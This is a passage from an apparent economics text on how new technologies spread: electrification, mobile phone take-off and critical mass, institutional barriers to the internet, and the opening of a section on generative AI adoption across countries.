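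Those estimates cover computer hardware and software. For electrification, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite David's account, in which firms took a generation to redesign factory layouts. The J-curve does not replace that account, because it better fits the years when firms were rebuilding. If owners were keeping their old factories, as the calculation above suggests, they were not yet spending much on new layouts, so little of that spending could have gone unmeasured.

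### Countries, farms and households

Countries that electrified their factories later often did so faster. The United States pioneered large power stations and regional networks, while Britain relied for much longer on small local suppliers. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan used steam power only briefly, and from the mid-1920s its factories electrified in step with those in the United States. David and Wright explain that a follower can adopt a developed technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

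Faster adoption did not bring equal gains. Productivity in British manufacturing, measured against labour and capital together, grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, compared with 5.3 per cent in the United States in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute much of the difference to complements that a country cannot import along with the motors. American managers had long experience of adapting to high wages, and the expanding high schools supplied workers who could readily learn new routines. In Britain, apprenticeships were in decline and nothing had replaced them.

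Within countries, rural areas usually got electricity last. A power line costs roughly as much per mile whether it serves a hundred customers or three. In the mid-1930s, about nine in ten American city homes had electricity, compared with about one in ten farms. Rural lines spread widely only after the federal government began lending money for them in 1935.

Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, notes that besides wires, rural electrification needed new organisations to finance and run the grids, national standards, and electric tools designed for farm work. A farmer in 1885 could easily have foreseen the electric lamp in the kitchen, but the water pump did far more for productivity and took much longer to arrive. Bryan, an economist, uses this history to argue that AI agents will face similar delays. His account of farming is a short illustration, and he does not estimate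 how much each missing complement mattered.

An experiment in western Kenya shows what can happen when a connection arrives without its complements. For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020), Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram offered connections to households in 150 rural communities that already had a transformer nearby, at prices set at random for each community. At the usual price of about $400, roughly 1 per cent of households signed up. At $171 about a quarter did, and when the connection was free nearly everyone accepted.

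Even if a whole community had joined at once, each connection would have cost about $660 to provide. Judging by the choices people made at different prices, a connection was worth only about $150 to the average household. Later surveys showed no meaningful improvement in incomes, health or schooling among the connected households, most of which owned few appliances and used very little power.

A subsidy raised the share of connected households from almost none to almost all, and daily life changed little. This is a clear example of adoption without much use, but it does not prove that electricity is worth little to poor households. Frequent power cuts, slow paperwork and a lack of credit probably held demand down, and a few years may be too short for families to save for appliances or start a business.

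### How typical is electricity?

Electricity started without a grid. Before most factories could buy cheap power, engineers had to develop alternating current and the steam turbine, and companies had to merge small local systems into large ones. Utilities also had to escape regulation by individual towns before investors would pay for regional networks. American factories began to buy most of their power from utilities in the same decade in which unit drive started to spread widely, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from waiting for cheap power and how much from waiting for new buildings. A technology that runs on existing networks would avoid the first of these delays, even if it required a lot of reorganisation.

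Steam power spread through American factories more slowly than electricity, although it required less reorganisation. According to Devine, the change from water to steam involved nothing like the factory redesign that came with electricity. Yet steam took 60 to 70 years to provide half of factory power, according to Atkeson and Kehoe, while electricity took about 35 years from its first use in a factory. Steam may have spread more slowly because it offered less of an improvement over a good water wheel. A long delay is therefore not by itself a sign that firms are reorganising.

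Researchers also disagree about when productivity took off. David and Wright see a sharp break, with manufacturing output per hour growing by 1.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914 and by 5.1 per cent a year in the 1920s. Atkeson and Kehoe describe a gradual rise, from 1.6 per cent a year in 1869–99 to 2.6 per cent in 1899–1929 and 3.3 per cent in 1949–69. Much of the disagreement comes from how they divide the years, since the 1899–1929 figure averages the boom of the 1920s with two slower decades.

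If there was a break, electricity looks like a technology that did little for forty years and then transformed industry within ten. If the rise was gradual, the gains from electricity were spread over most of a century, and the 1920s were an unusually good decade for several reasons. The gradual reading seems more plausible because higher wages, the investment boom and the spread of Henry Ford's assembly line all fell in the same few years, and factories kept finding new uses for electric power, such as automatic machine controls, long after 1929.

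David and Wright warn against using the curve for electricity to predict the spread of computers, because later choices by firms and governments shape the path. Atkeson and Kehoe offer a reason to expect a shorter delay. Where technology is already changing quickly, firms have had less time to build up know-how in their old methods, so they lose less by switching. When Atkeson and Kehoe started their model from a fast-growing economy instead of the economy of 1869, new designs reached half of output in 14 years.

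Whether another technology will resemble electricity depends on several things a forecaster can try to measure. One is how much money and time its complements require, relative to the price of the technology itself, and whether the user or somebody else has to build them. Another is the age of the existing plant or, in an office, how many useful years current systems have left and how much skill staff would lose by abandoning them. The most important is how much a firm can gain without reorganising. Factory owners in 1900 could save less than 1 per cent of costs that way, whereas a redesigned plant might have produced 20 to 30 per cent more output. Owners would have far less reason to delay adopting a technology that delivered most of its benefit in the old layout.

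## Mobile phones: take-off and critical mass

Mobile phones caught on slowly at first, but not for the reasons that held back electric factories, since buying a phone does not require rebuilding anything. Scandinavian networks opened in the early 1980s, but for about ten years most European customers were business people or wealthy. In the 1990s, subscriptions multiplied within a few years in one country after another.

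Take-off is the point at which slow early adoption turns into rapid growth, and it can usually be identified from yearly sales alone. Critical mass is one possible cause of take-off. It is the number of users above which adoption would keep growing even if prices, rules and the product stayed the same. A product can also take off without a critical mass, for example because its price falls or a monopoly ends.

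### Locating a take-off

The simplest way to date take-off is to look for a jump in sales. But a rise from 1,000 to 3,000 units a year triples sales while hardly anyone owns the product, whereas a 50 per cent rise on sales of a million is a boom. In *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis therefore set a threshold for yearly growth that falls as sales get larger, and date take-off to the first year in which growth exceeds it. For American household durables launched after the Second World War, take-off came on average six years after launch. By then the price had fallen to 63 per cent of its original level, and 1.7 per cent of potential buyers owned the product.

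Tellis, Stremersch and Yin applied a similar rule to ten kinds of product in 16 European countries in *The International Takeoff of New Products* (2003). The average wait for takeoff was again six years, but it was roughly half as long in Scandinavia as around the Mediterranean, and four times as long for kitchen and laundry appliances as for entertainment products. Culture explained some of the differences between countries, and economic factors explained little. Chandrasekaran and Tellis later studied 16 products in 31 countries, rich and poor, in *Global Takeoff of New Products* (2008), and found that wealth mattered as well as culture. The two results are compatible because incomes differ much less within Western Europe than across the world.

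Another method is to fit an S-curve to the data and place critical mass at the point where growth accelerates fastest. *The Critical Mass of Wireless Communications* uses this method to compare developed and developing economies. Its curve comes from the Bass model, in which some people adopt a product on their own initiative and others because existing users influence them. In *ICT Diffusion in Developing Countries* (2015), the economist Ewa Lechman likewise uses each country's curve to identify a critical year and a critical penetration rate.

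The problem with using the sharpest bend to identify critical mass is that every S-curve has one. On a logistic curve, if x is the share of the ceiling reached so far, growth is proportional to x(1 − x) and acceleration to x(1 − x)(1 − 2x). The sharpest bend is where acceleration peaks, at x = 0.21, the smaller root of 6x² − 6x + 1 = 0. The method therefore puts critical mass at 21 per cent of the ceiling for any product that follows a logistic curve. In the Bass model, the bend comes earlier if more people adopt on their own initiative. It comes at 13 per cent if the influence of existing users, at full adoption, is ten times as strong as people's own initiative.

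This method dates critical mass for hybrid corn in Iowa to about 1937, although hybrid seed has no such threshold. The bend in the adoption curve is a reasonable way to date a take-off, but it is not evidence that the number of users caused the take-off.

### A numerical example

To detect a critical mass, researchers need a model of how demand depends on the number of existing users. In a hypothetical town, people with mobile phones can call only each other. The monthly value of a phone to a resident is a personal amount between $0 and $100, multiplied by the share of residents who have a phone. The personal amounts are spread evenly across that range, and a subscription costs $16 a month.

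When half the town has a phone, a resident with a personal amount of $60 values the service at $30 and subscribes. A resident with a personal amount of $20 values it at $10 and does not. In general, people subscribe if their personal amount is more than $16 divided by the current share of users, so

next month's share = 1 − 0.16 / this month's share

or zero if the result is negative. The table follows the town from three starting points.

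| Month | $16 a month, starting at 19% | $16 a month, starting at 21% | $9 a month, starting at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 21% | 15% |
| 1 | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 0% | 51% | 88% |
| 4 | 0% | 69% | 90% |
| 5 | 0% | 77% | 90% |

At $16 the critical mass is 20 per cent of the town. A network that starts just below it collapses, while one that starts just above it grows without help until it settles at 80 per cent. At $9 the critical mass is only 10 per cent, so a network with 15 per cent, which would have failed at $16, spreads to nearly everyone. Above $25 no network can survive. The critical mass therefore changes with the price.

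The example leaves out the fact that real mobile phones could call landlines from the first day. Suppose that the town's landlines are worth as much to a mobile user as another 20 per cent of residents with mobile phones would be. Then at $16, starting from no mobile users, the share of residents who subscribe is 20 per cent in the first month, 60 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. The service no longer needs a critical mass to grow, although each new user still makes it more valuable to the others.

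### Did mobile phones have a critical mass?

Economists who have estimated models of this kind disagree. Baraldi (2008), in *Network Externalities and Critical Mass in the Mobile Telephone Network*, used the price of a three-minute call and the number of subscribers in 30 OECD countries from 1989 to 2006. She found strong network effects and a demand curve shaped like an upside-down U, so the price people will pay first rises with the number of subscribers and then falls. The imaginary town's demand curve has the same shape. The highest price at which a share x of the town will keep its phones is $100 × x(1 − x), which rises until half the town has joined. A critical mass can exist only on the rising part of the curve.

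*Estimating critical mass in the global cellular telephony market* (Grajek and Kretschmer, 2008) also reported critical mass in digital mobile telephony. The critical point differed between countries, mainly because of socioeconomic characteristics and the extent of competition. The later journal version, *Identifying critical mass in the global cellular telephony market* (Grajek and Kretschmer, 2012), instead concluded that the effect of existing users was generally too weak to produce a critical mass, except in the first countries to introduce the technology.

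The 2012 conclusion seems more plausible. Early subscribers could call the many people who had landlines, which weakens any threshold. Prices also fell as subscriber numbers rose, but this would happen with any product getting cheaper to make, so the evidence for a critical mass has to come from the few observations on the rising part of the curve. In the simple model, a market soon leaves that part because it either collapses or grows quickly. The exception for the first countries also fits the model, since prices were highest there and a high price raises the critical mass.

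If a larger network is more useful, each subscriber should make more calls as it grows. In a separate study of second-generation (digital) networks, Grajek and Kretschmer found that differences among adopters outweighed this effect. Later subscribers differed from early ones, so growth in subscriptions was not a good guide to growth in calls.

### What set off growth in Europe

First-generation mobile phones sent speech as an analogue radio signal, which used frequencies inefficiently, so only a few customers in an area could talk at once. Most European governments gave a single licence, almost always to the landline monopoly. Countries also chose incompatible standards. According to Koski and Kretschmer, eight analogue standards were in use around the world, and none had enough subscribers to become the global standard. Manufacturers had to make phones for small national markets, and customers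 usually could not use their phones abroad.

Digital networks, which European countries began to open in the early 1990s, could serve three to four times as many customers as analogue ones on the same frequencies. European governments also agreed on one standard, GSM, and a European directive required them to license at least two operators. Capacity, compatibility and competition therefore improved at nearly the same time.

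Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The diffusion of mobile telecommunication services in the European Union*, tried to separate these causes. They fitted logistic curves to yearly subscriber numbers in all EU member states and let the speed of adoption change when a country introduced digital service or a second operator. The move to digital had a major effect, and competition had a significant but smaller one.

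*The Diffusion of Mobile Telecommunications Services in the European Union* (Gruber and Verboven, 1998), an earlier version of the study, found that digital service sharply increased the speed of adoption, but subscriber numbers did not jump when it began. A second operator made more difference in the analogue period than in the digital one, possibly because analogue prices were much higher. Gruber and Verboven suggest that the extra capacity of digital networks led even monopolists to cut prices, since they now had room for more customers.

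The study's weak point is prices. Gruber and Verboven did not have price data for every country and year, so they use digital service and competition as stand-ins. Their estimates show that subscriptions grew faster after the move to digital, but not how much of the increase came from cheaper calls, better phones or the common standard.

The common standard may also have had a drawback. Koski and Kretschmer found that a single digital standard brought new operators into the market sooner and sped up adoption, but weakened price competition. A government that wants both fast adoption and low prices may therefore have to trade one off against the other.

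Countries that issued their first licences late caught up because adoption was faster once it began. Networks and phones had become cheaper by then, and operators could learn from countries that had started earlier. Even so, Gruber and Verboven did not expect the late starters to draw level until about 2006. That date is only a rough indication of how long a late licence matters, because it comes from a simplified model in which all countries converge in the same year and then drift apart again.

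Their attempt to estimate the ceiling shows how unreliable such forecasts can be. They got a precise figure for the share of the population that would eventually have a mobile phone when they assumed that adoption proceeded at the same underlying speed in every country. But when they let the speed differ between countries, which fitted the data better, their estimates became almost useless. The industry's own forecasts had consistently been too low.

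Cheaper phones and prepaid billing then brought in people who could not afford a contract. In the United States a handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s. Ten years later the cheapest cost less than $100, and network operators gave many away to attract subscribers. Contract customers pay for their calls at the end of the month, so operators must check that they can pay. Prepaid cards, which European operators introduced in the mid-1990s, removed the credit check, the monthly bill and the need for a bank account. In countries where only callers pay, customers could also keep a phone mainly to receive calls and spend very little.

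### Nigeria year by year

Nigeria had fewer than one telephone line per 100 people at the end of the 1990s, when the World Bank classed it as a low-income country. The state telephone company dominated the market, and only a few tens of thousands of people had mobile phones. In January 2001 the government auctioned licences for digital networks at $285 million each, and the first network opened in August. The table uses subscription figures from the Nigerian Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator.

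| Year | Mobile subscriptions (millions) | Per 100 people (approximate) | Added during the year (millions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | – |
| 2002 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 489% |
| 2003 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 101% |
| 2004 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 191% |
| 2005 | 18.3 | 13 | 9.1 | 99% |
| 2006 | 32.2 | 23 | 13.9 | 76% |
| 2007 | 40.4 | 28 | 8.2 | 26% |
| 2008 | 63.0 | 42 | 22.6 | 56% |

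The date of take-off depends on how it is defined. Percentage growth was highest in 2002, but from a tiny base. In 2004 the number of new subscriptions almost quadrupled, so an observer at the end of that year might have concluded that take-off began at 2 to 7 subscriptions per 100 people. But the largest acceleration came in 2008, when there were already 28 per 100 people. A smooth curve through all eight years would hide the slowdown in 2007 and the surge that followed.

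The surge of 2004 came after Globacom, a Nigerian company, opened its network in August 2003 and charged for calls by the second, while its rivals still charged by the minute. Per-second billing makes a twenty-second call much cheaper, which matters most to people with little money. The timing suggests that competition and price drove the growth, but networks were also reaching more towns, and every new subscriber gave the others one more person to call. Yearly totals for one country cannot separate these effects.

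The totals also overstate the number of users. Many Nigerians had SIM cards for two or three networks, because calls between networks cost more and each network had gaps in its coverage. Almost all subscriptions were prepaid, so a card could remain in the statistics for some time after its owner stopped using it.

### Leapfrogging

Leapfrogging is the adoption of a newer technology without first building the older one it replaces. Nigeria, for example, had about 0.6 million landlines in 2001 and 1.3 million in 2008, when it had 63 million mobile subscriptions. Most Nigerians with a phone had never had a landline.

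Leapfrogging was possible because mobile service was cheaper to build. Each landline needs its own wire, whereas one mast serves everyone nearby. Gruber and Verboven cite an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union that a new digital mobile subscriber cost less than half as much to connect as a digital landline, and that the cost was falling rapidly. In one version of their model, countries with more landlines adopted mobile phones more slowly, which is consistent with people treating the two as substitutes. They could not measure the effect precisely because rich countries had both more landlines and more money to spend on mobile phones.

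Nigeria skipped the wires to people's homes, but mobile operators still needed high-capacity links between cities. They also ran many masts on diesel generators because the power grid was unreliable, and they passed the cost on in the price of calls. A country that skips an old technology still has to supply what the new one needs.

### Coverage and use

Fink and colleagues see "compelling evidence of technological leapfrogging" in their estimate that 4G intensity in developing countries, measured by the number of people within range of a signal, is 135 per cent of the level in advanced economies. This cannot be a direct comparison of the share of people covered, because nearly everyone in advanced economies has coverage. The estimate comes from a model that also adjusts for the size of the economy and the date 4G arrived. Intensity also varies widely between countries, which is another reason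 for caution. The median across the 32 countries in the estimate is about 122 per cent, but in the top tenth intensity is about three times the level in advanced economies.

Data on use look very different. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, reported in 2024 that about 57 per cent of the world's population used mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2023. About 39 per cent lived within range of a mobile broadband network but did not use it, and only 4 per cent had no coverage. In sub-Saharan Africa about 27 per cent used mobile internet, 60 per cent had coverage but did not use it, and 13 per cent had no coverage.

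For every African without a signal, more than four had one but did not go online. A new mast would not help them, because they usually lack an affordable smartphone, the skills to use it or a reason to pay for data. Households have to acquire most of these complements for themselves.

Intensity was 28 per cent for landlines and 43 per cent for mobile phones, so leapfrogging narrowed the gap in telephones, but by much less than the 4G figure suggests.

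### Can a threshold predict take-off?

The thresholds above are hard to use for predicting when a new product will take off, because nearly all of them come from products that had already done so. Golder and Tellis's average of 1.7 per cent is the share of users that successful products had when their sales jumped, but many other products may have reached that share and then stalled. A forecaster would need to know how many did. The bend of an S-curve is no easier to use in advance, because its position depends on the ceiling, which Gruber and Verboven could not estimate reliably even with more than a decade of data.

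A forecaster also cannot safely apply one country's threshold to another. Where Grajek and Kretschmer did find a critical mass, it varied with social conditions and competition. In the imaginary town, the critical mass halves when the price falls from $16 to $9. An observer who saw that network grow from 15 per cent without knowing about the price cut would put the critical mass at 15 per cent or less, which is too low for the original price. Mobile phone prices fell almost everywhere while subscriptions rose, so estimates from real data constantly risk this error.

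A temporary price cut would be a better test. Suppose the imaginary town's operator charges $9 for three months and then goes back to $16. The network grows from 15 to 88 per cent, then settles at 80 per cent. Without the discount, it would have collapsed. If people did not care how many others had phones, those who had joined only for the discount would leave when it ended. A lasting effect from a temporary discount would therefore suggest a critical mass rather than a simple response to price.

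Even this test is imperfect for phones, because a customer who bought one at a discount still has it afterwards and needs only to keep paying for calls. The test would work better for a service that people rent by the month and can cancel without losing anything. The test would also require an operator willing to raise prices again in some towns but not others, which companies in a growing market have little reason to do.

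## The internet: institutional barriers

The internet could spread faster than electricity or mobile phones because it first ran on existing telephone lines. It reached the average country about six years after its invention, but for a long time few people in most countries used it. In 2000, less than 1 per cent of people were online in 73 of the 184 countries covered by *The Digital Divide* (Milner, 2006).

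The table gives 2001 figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that collects telecoms statistics. Chinn and Fairlie (2007), in *The determinants of the global digital divide*, grouped them by region.

| Region, 2001 | Internet users per 100 people | Personal computers per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 49.8 | 61.1 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 16.5 | 18.1 |
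| East Asia and Pacific | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| South Asia | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Wealth clearly did not explain all the variation in internet use. South Korea had 52 users per 100 people, more than the United States (50) or Japan (38), though it was poorer than both. The figures for poor countries are rough because the ITU sometimes estimated users by multiplying the number of internet-connected computers by an assumed factor, which probably missed many people who shared a machine.

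### What explained the gap

Economists and political scientists tried to explain these differences with cross-country regressions, which estimate how much internet use varies with one factor, such as income, among countries that are alike in the other factors measured.

Caselli and Coleman (2001), in *Cross-Country Technology Diffusion*, studied investment in computers in up to 89 countries between 1970 and 1990, using computer imports per worker as a stand-in. Computer imports per worker were higher in countries that had better-educated workers, imported more from industrialised OECD members, and had more secure property rights, although the property-rights result did not hold in all of their smaller samples. NBER's summary of the paper, *How Technology Spreads* (2001), singles out the education of the labour force.

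Chinn and Fairlie covered 161 countries from 1999 to 2001. They measured institutions with the World Bank's index of regulatory quality, which combines information on policies such as price controls with perceptions of how heavily regulation burdens business. The index has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The table shows how many more computers or internet users per 100 people were associated with each difference between countries.

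| Difference between countries | Computers, fuller model (227 observations) | Computers, wider sample (417) | Internet, fuller model (228) | Internet, wider sample (470) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 more income per person | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| One more telephone line per 100 people | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.15 |
| One more year of schooling | 0.95 | not included | 0.91 (borderline) | not included |
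| One point more on regulatory quality | 3.8 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 2.7 |

Income has nearly the same effect in all four columns. The regressions on wider samples include more poor countries but leave out schooling, electricity and telephone charges. In those regressions, the effect of regulation is about half as large for computers and less than half as large for the internet. Electricity mattered only up to about 6,000 kilowatt-hours per person a year, roughly the German level. Below that, each extra 1,000 kilowatt-hours went with 1.9 more internet users per 100 people.

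Chinn and Fairlie then calculated how much each factor contributed to the gap in internet use between the United States and each region by multiplying the difference in the factor by its effect. Income per person, for example, was $33,645 in the United States and $3,077 in sub-Saharan Africa, after adjusting for local prices. Each $1,000 of income was associated with 0.94 percentage points more internet use, so the difference of about $30,600 accounts for 28.7 points of the 42.4-point gap, or 68 per cent.

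| Factor | Share of the computer gap between the US and sub-Saharan Africa | Share of the internet gap |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 53% | 68% |
| Telephone lines | 41% | 16% |
| Electricity | 16% | 23% |
| Schooling | 14% | 18% |
| Regulatory quality | 12% | 26% |
| Age of the population | −32% | −33% |
| Share of people in cities | −10% | −10% |
| Telephone charges and trade | 2% | 1% |

A negative figure means that the factor narrowed the gap. Africa's population is young, and in these estimates countries with more children had more computers and internet users. The gap would therefore have been wider if Africa had had the American age structure.

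The shares in the internet column add up to 109 per cent of the gap. The model predicts a gap of 46 points when only 44 per cent of Americans were online, which would put African use below zero. This happens because Chinn and Fairlie fitted straight lines to a share that follows an S-curve, so the percentages are best read as a rough ranking. Regulation's rank is also uncertain, because its share of the African gap falls from 26 to about 11 per cent with the smaller effect from the wider sample.

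Milner studied whether political institutions affected the spread of the internet, using data on about 190 countries from 1991 to 2001. In 2000, 12 per cent of people were online in the average democracy and 2 per cent in the average autocracy. Some of this difference reflects wealth, but democracies also had higher rates within each income group: 30 against 17 per cent in rich countries, 6 against 2 in middle-income ones and 0.5 against 0.3 in poor ones.

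After controlling for income, population and the share of people living in cities, Milner found that each additional point on a 21-point scale from full autocracy to full democracy went with about 3 per cent more internet users. Over the whole scale this compounds to about 90 per cent more, which is a large effect but much smaller than the sixfold difference in the raw averages.

Mauro Guillén and Sandra Suárez's *Explaining the Global Digital Divide* (2005) studied 118 countries from 1997 to 2001. It found more internet use in democracies, in countries with a stronger position in the world economy, in more cosmopolitan societies, and where governments had privatised telecoms and opened them to competition. Milner also found more internet use in democracies, but found that privatisation in the same decade had no lasting effect on the number of connected computers and, if anything, slightly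 reduced the number of users.

A government that sells a telephone monopoly without allowing competitors turns a public monopoly into a private one, which may explain the disagreement. *Telecommunications Reform, Internet Use and Mobile Phone Adoption in the Developing World* compares four kinds of reform and argues for an independent regulator.

### How institutions held the internet back

In the 1990s most households went online by telephoning an internet provider. Where the telephone company charged for local calls by the minute, an hour online cost as much as 20 three-minute calls. At 10 cents per three-minute call, a household that spent an hour online each day would pay $60 a month before the provider's own fee, nearly a quarter of the average income in sub-Saharan Africa. The telephone company also rented lines to the internet providers, so a monopoly could raise the cost of access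 through both call charges and line rentals. In Jordan, according to Milner, the government taxed access heavily and told its telephone monopoly to keep prices high. Fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online around 2000.

The statistical evidence on prices is mixed. A study of 21 Asia-Pacific economies found less internet use where local calls cost more, but Chinn and Fairlie found no effect of either call charges or monthly subscription charges worldwide. They suggest that differences in income and institutions outweigh the effect of prices when a sample includes very poor countries. Alternatively, official prices may be a poor measure of the barrier, because a monopoly may charge little for a telephone line and still make customers wait years for one.

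Governments also restricted access directly. Milner describes several methods:

- Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen sent all foreign traffic through a few points where officials could filter it.
- China had too much traffic for this, so it made internet providers responsible for monitoring their customers. In 2002 it required them to sign a pledge of self-discipline or risk losing their access.
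- Cuba allowed connections mainly in a few public institutions, and less than 1 per cent of Cubans had an email account in 2000.

Censorship can reduce the number of users even when everyone is allowed online, because it removes some of the content that would attract people and makes them afraid of surveillance. Providers then expect fewer customers and invest less, which makes the network less useful to everyone else. Milner argues that autocrats have more power to impose such controls and more reason to, because the internet helps their opponents organise. A democratic government can also promise investors more credibly that it will not impose them later.

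Shanthi Kalathil and Taylor Boas doubted that autocrats would want to keep the internet out. They studied eight authoritarian governments and concluded in 2003 that these governments could steer the internet's development to serve their own goals. If so, an autocrat could allow millions of users and still control what they read.

A third barrier is weak protection of investment. Andonova (2006), in *Mobile phones, the Internet and the institutional environment*, argues that this is why the internet depended more on institutions than mobile phones did. A company that lays telephone cables cannot take them away if the government seizes the network or forces the company to sell at a loss. The parts of a mobile network are easier to remove and use elsewhere.

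Suppose that investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and see a 15 per cent chance each year that the government will make the network worthless to them. A cable network then has to earn about 25 per cent a year. A mobile operator that could recover 60 per cent of its investment in that event would need to earn only about 16 per cent. Many projects could earn 16 per cent but not 25, so they would be worth building only at the lower rate. Andonova's comparison across countries supports the argument, since internet access depended strongly on the quality of the investment climate and mobile phone use depended on it less.

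### Lobbying against a rival technology

Companies that sell an older technology may also persuade a government to obstruct its replacement. In the fifteenth century, the scribes' guild of Paris delayed the introduction of printing there by 20 years. In *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2005) try to go beyond such anecdotes with a model and a test.

In the model, old producers offer politicians money to regulate the new technology so heavily that the old one can still compete. The politicians weigh the payment against the cost of getting the rule through other institutions and the risk that voters will remove them for it. The smallest payment they will accept is

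payment = S + 2b(1 − β)

S is the cost of passing the rule, b is the value of each further period in office, and β is the chance of staying in office after passing the rule, relative to the chance without it. The 2 reflects the two periods that remain after the decision.

Suppose S is 2 and b is 10. If a dictator's position does not depend on the rule, β is 1 and a payment of 2 is enough. If the rule lowers an elected government's chance of staying in power by 30 per cent, β is 0.7 and the payment must be at least 8. An industry that would earn an extra 5 from the delay can therefore buy protection from the dictator but not from the elected government. If the old industry has many small competitors, their profits may be too small to be worth paying to protect.

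Comin and Hobijn tested whether lobbying slows the spread of new technologies, using data on 20 technologies in 23 advanced countries over two centuries. Most lobbying leaves no record, so instead of measuring it they compared two groups of technologies, those that replaced an older technology and those that did not. If lobbying matters, bad institutions should slow the first group more than the second. They found this pattern in countries with military regimes, ineffective courts or no democratic executive.

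They also found that an independent legislature slowed the spread of technologies that competed with an older one, although people usually consider legislative independence a mark of good government. In the model, other institutions have less power to stop an independent legislature, so it can pass a harmful rule more easily.

Internet calls threatened the income telephone companies earned from international calls, and these companies often owned the lines internet providers needed. This kind of lobbying should otherwise have been limited, because the internet did not replace one specific older technology.

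### Estonia and Latvia

Estonia and Latvia, two similar neighbouring countries, show differences that the regressions average over. Both left the Soviet Union in 1991, and Estonia was only somewhat richer in the early 2000s. Both sold a large stake in the national telephone company to foreign investors and gave it a temporary monopoly. Estonia's monopoly on fixed lines lasted until the end of 2000. Latvia granted a twenty-year monopoly in 1994 but agreed to end it early when joining the World Trade Organization, and competition began in 2003. From 1997 Estonia also ran a national programme, Tiger Leap, that put computers and internet connections in schools.

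In 2004 about 50 per cent of Estonians aged 16 to 74 had used the internet in the previous three months, compared with 33 per cent of Latvians, according to Eurostat survey data in Watanabe (2026), *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*. Income explains little of this gap. Even if Estonians had earned $3,000 a year more than Latvians, Chinn and Fairlie's estimate would predict a gap of only about 3 percentage points.

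Most of the difference was among people with little formal education, of whom 42 per cent were online in Estonia and 19 per cent in Latvia. Among the highly educated, the figures were 69 and 64 per cent. The survey counts teenagers still at school as having little education, so the pattern fits a programme that worked through schools. Cheaper access could also explain it, since high prices would have kept out poorer people first. Estonia's close ties with Finland, one of the most connected countries in the world, may have helped as well. Two countries are too few to separate these explanations, but together the explanations make it plausible that policy delayed the internet in Latvia by several years.

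### Separating institutions from income and education

Rich countries tend to be democratic, well educated and well regulated, and any of these could explain their high internet use. Comparing countries in a single year is a weak way to tell which does. In such a comparison for 2000, Pippa Norris found that democracies had more people online, but the effect was no longer significant when she allowed for other social and economic differences.

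Chinn and Fairlie had three years of data, but most of the variation was still between countries. Their method also assumes that unmeasured factors, such as a habit of good administration, are unrelated to the measured ones. They checked this by comparing each country only with itself over time. The estimated effect of regulation on internet use became somewhat smaller, but other results were implausible, with an extra year of schooling appearing to reduce the number of computers by 10 per 100 people. Schooling and institutions hardly change in three years, so this check could not show whether the assumption holds.

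Another weakness of the regulatory index is that it relies partly on perceptions, and people may rate a country's regulators more highly because the country is prosperous.

Milner's eleven years of data suit this kind of comparison better, because some countries changed their political system in that time. But governments that became more democratic often opened their markets as well, so economic reform may explain part of the effect. Paul Allison and Richard Waterman also showed in 2002 that this form of regression does not fully remove permanent differences between countries.

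Comin and Hobijn's design is best at separating the effect of institutions from those of income and education. A rich or well-educated population should adopt all technologies faster, so income and education cannot easily explain why institutions matter more for technologies with an older rival. The design's main weakness is that replacing an old technology differs from adopting one where there was none, even without lobbying, as it did for the owners of belt-driven factories. If military governments also discouraged investment, old equipment would have stayed in use longer under them, and the results would look much the same. The test also covers only advanced countries, so it is weaker evidence about the places where internet use was lowest.

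Taken together, the studies indicate that income is the largest single factor in the gap in internet use between rich and poor countries. Institutions also contribute, but they probably account for well under a third of the gap.

### After smartphones

Smartphones removed the need for a telephone line and a computer, the two things that had tied internet use most closely to the old monopolies. If Andonova is right, they also shifted investment to equipment that investors can more easily move out of a government's reach.

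Some of the political barriers only delayed adoption. In 2001 China had fewer than 3 internet users per 100 people. By the end of 2024 it had about 1.1 billion users, nearly four-fifths of its population, and it censored the internet more thoroughly than before. Saudi Arabia had less than 1 per cent of its people online in 2000 and now has nearly everyone. Kalathil and Boas were more accurate about these two governments than the figures for 2000 suggested. Once the authorities could control what people did online, they had little reason to limit the number of users. Latvia caught up too, and more than nine in ten people in both Baltic countries now use the internet.

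Poor countries have not caught up with rich ones in internet use. The ITU estimated in *Facts and Figures 2024* that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries were online, compared with 27 per cent in low-income ones. In 2000, according to Milner, the figures were about 30 per cent in rich democracies and 0.5 per cent in poor ones. The ratio between rich and poor fell from about 60 to 1 to less than 4 to 1, while the difference grew from about 30 percentage points to 66, so whether the digital divide has narrowed or widened depends on the measure. Both changes are normal when one group starts up an S-curve long after another.

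Measuring the gap in years avoids this problem. Low-income countries in 2024 had roughly the level of internet use that rich democracies had reached in 2000, a lag of about 24 years, even though the internet had reached them within a few years.

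## Generative AI assistants across countries

The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release in November 2022. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users a year after launch and about 700 million by July 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. It says AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half of the population uses it, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10 per cent.

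### The personal computer and the internet at the same age

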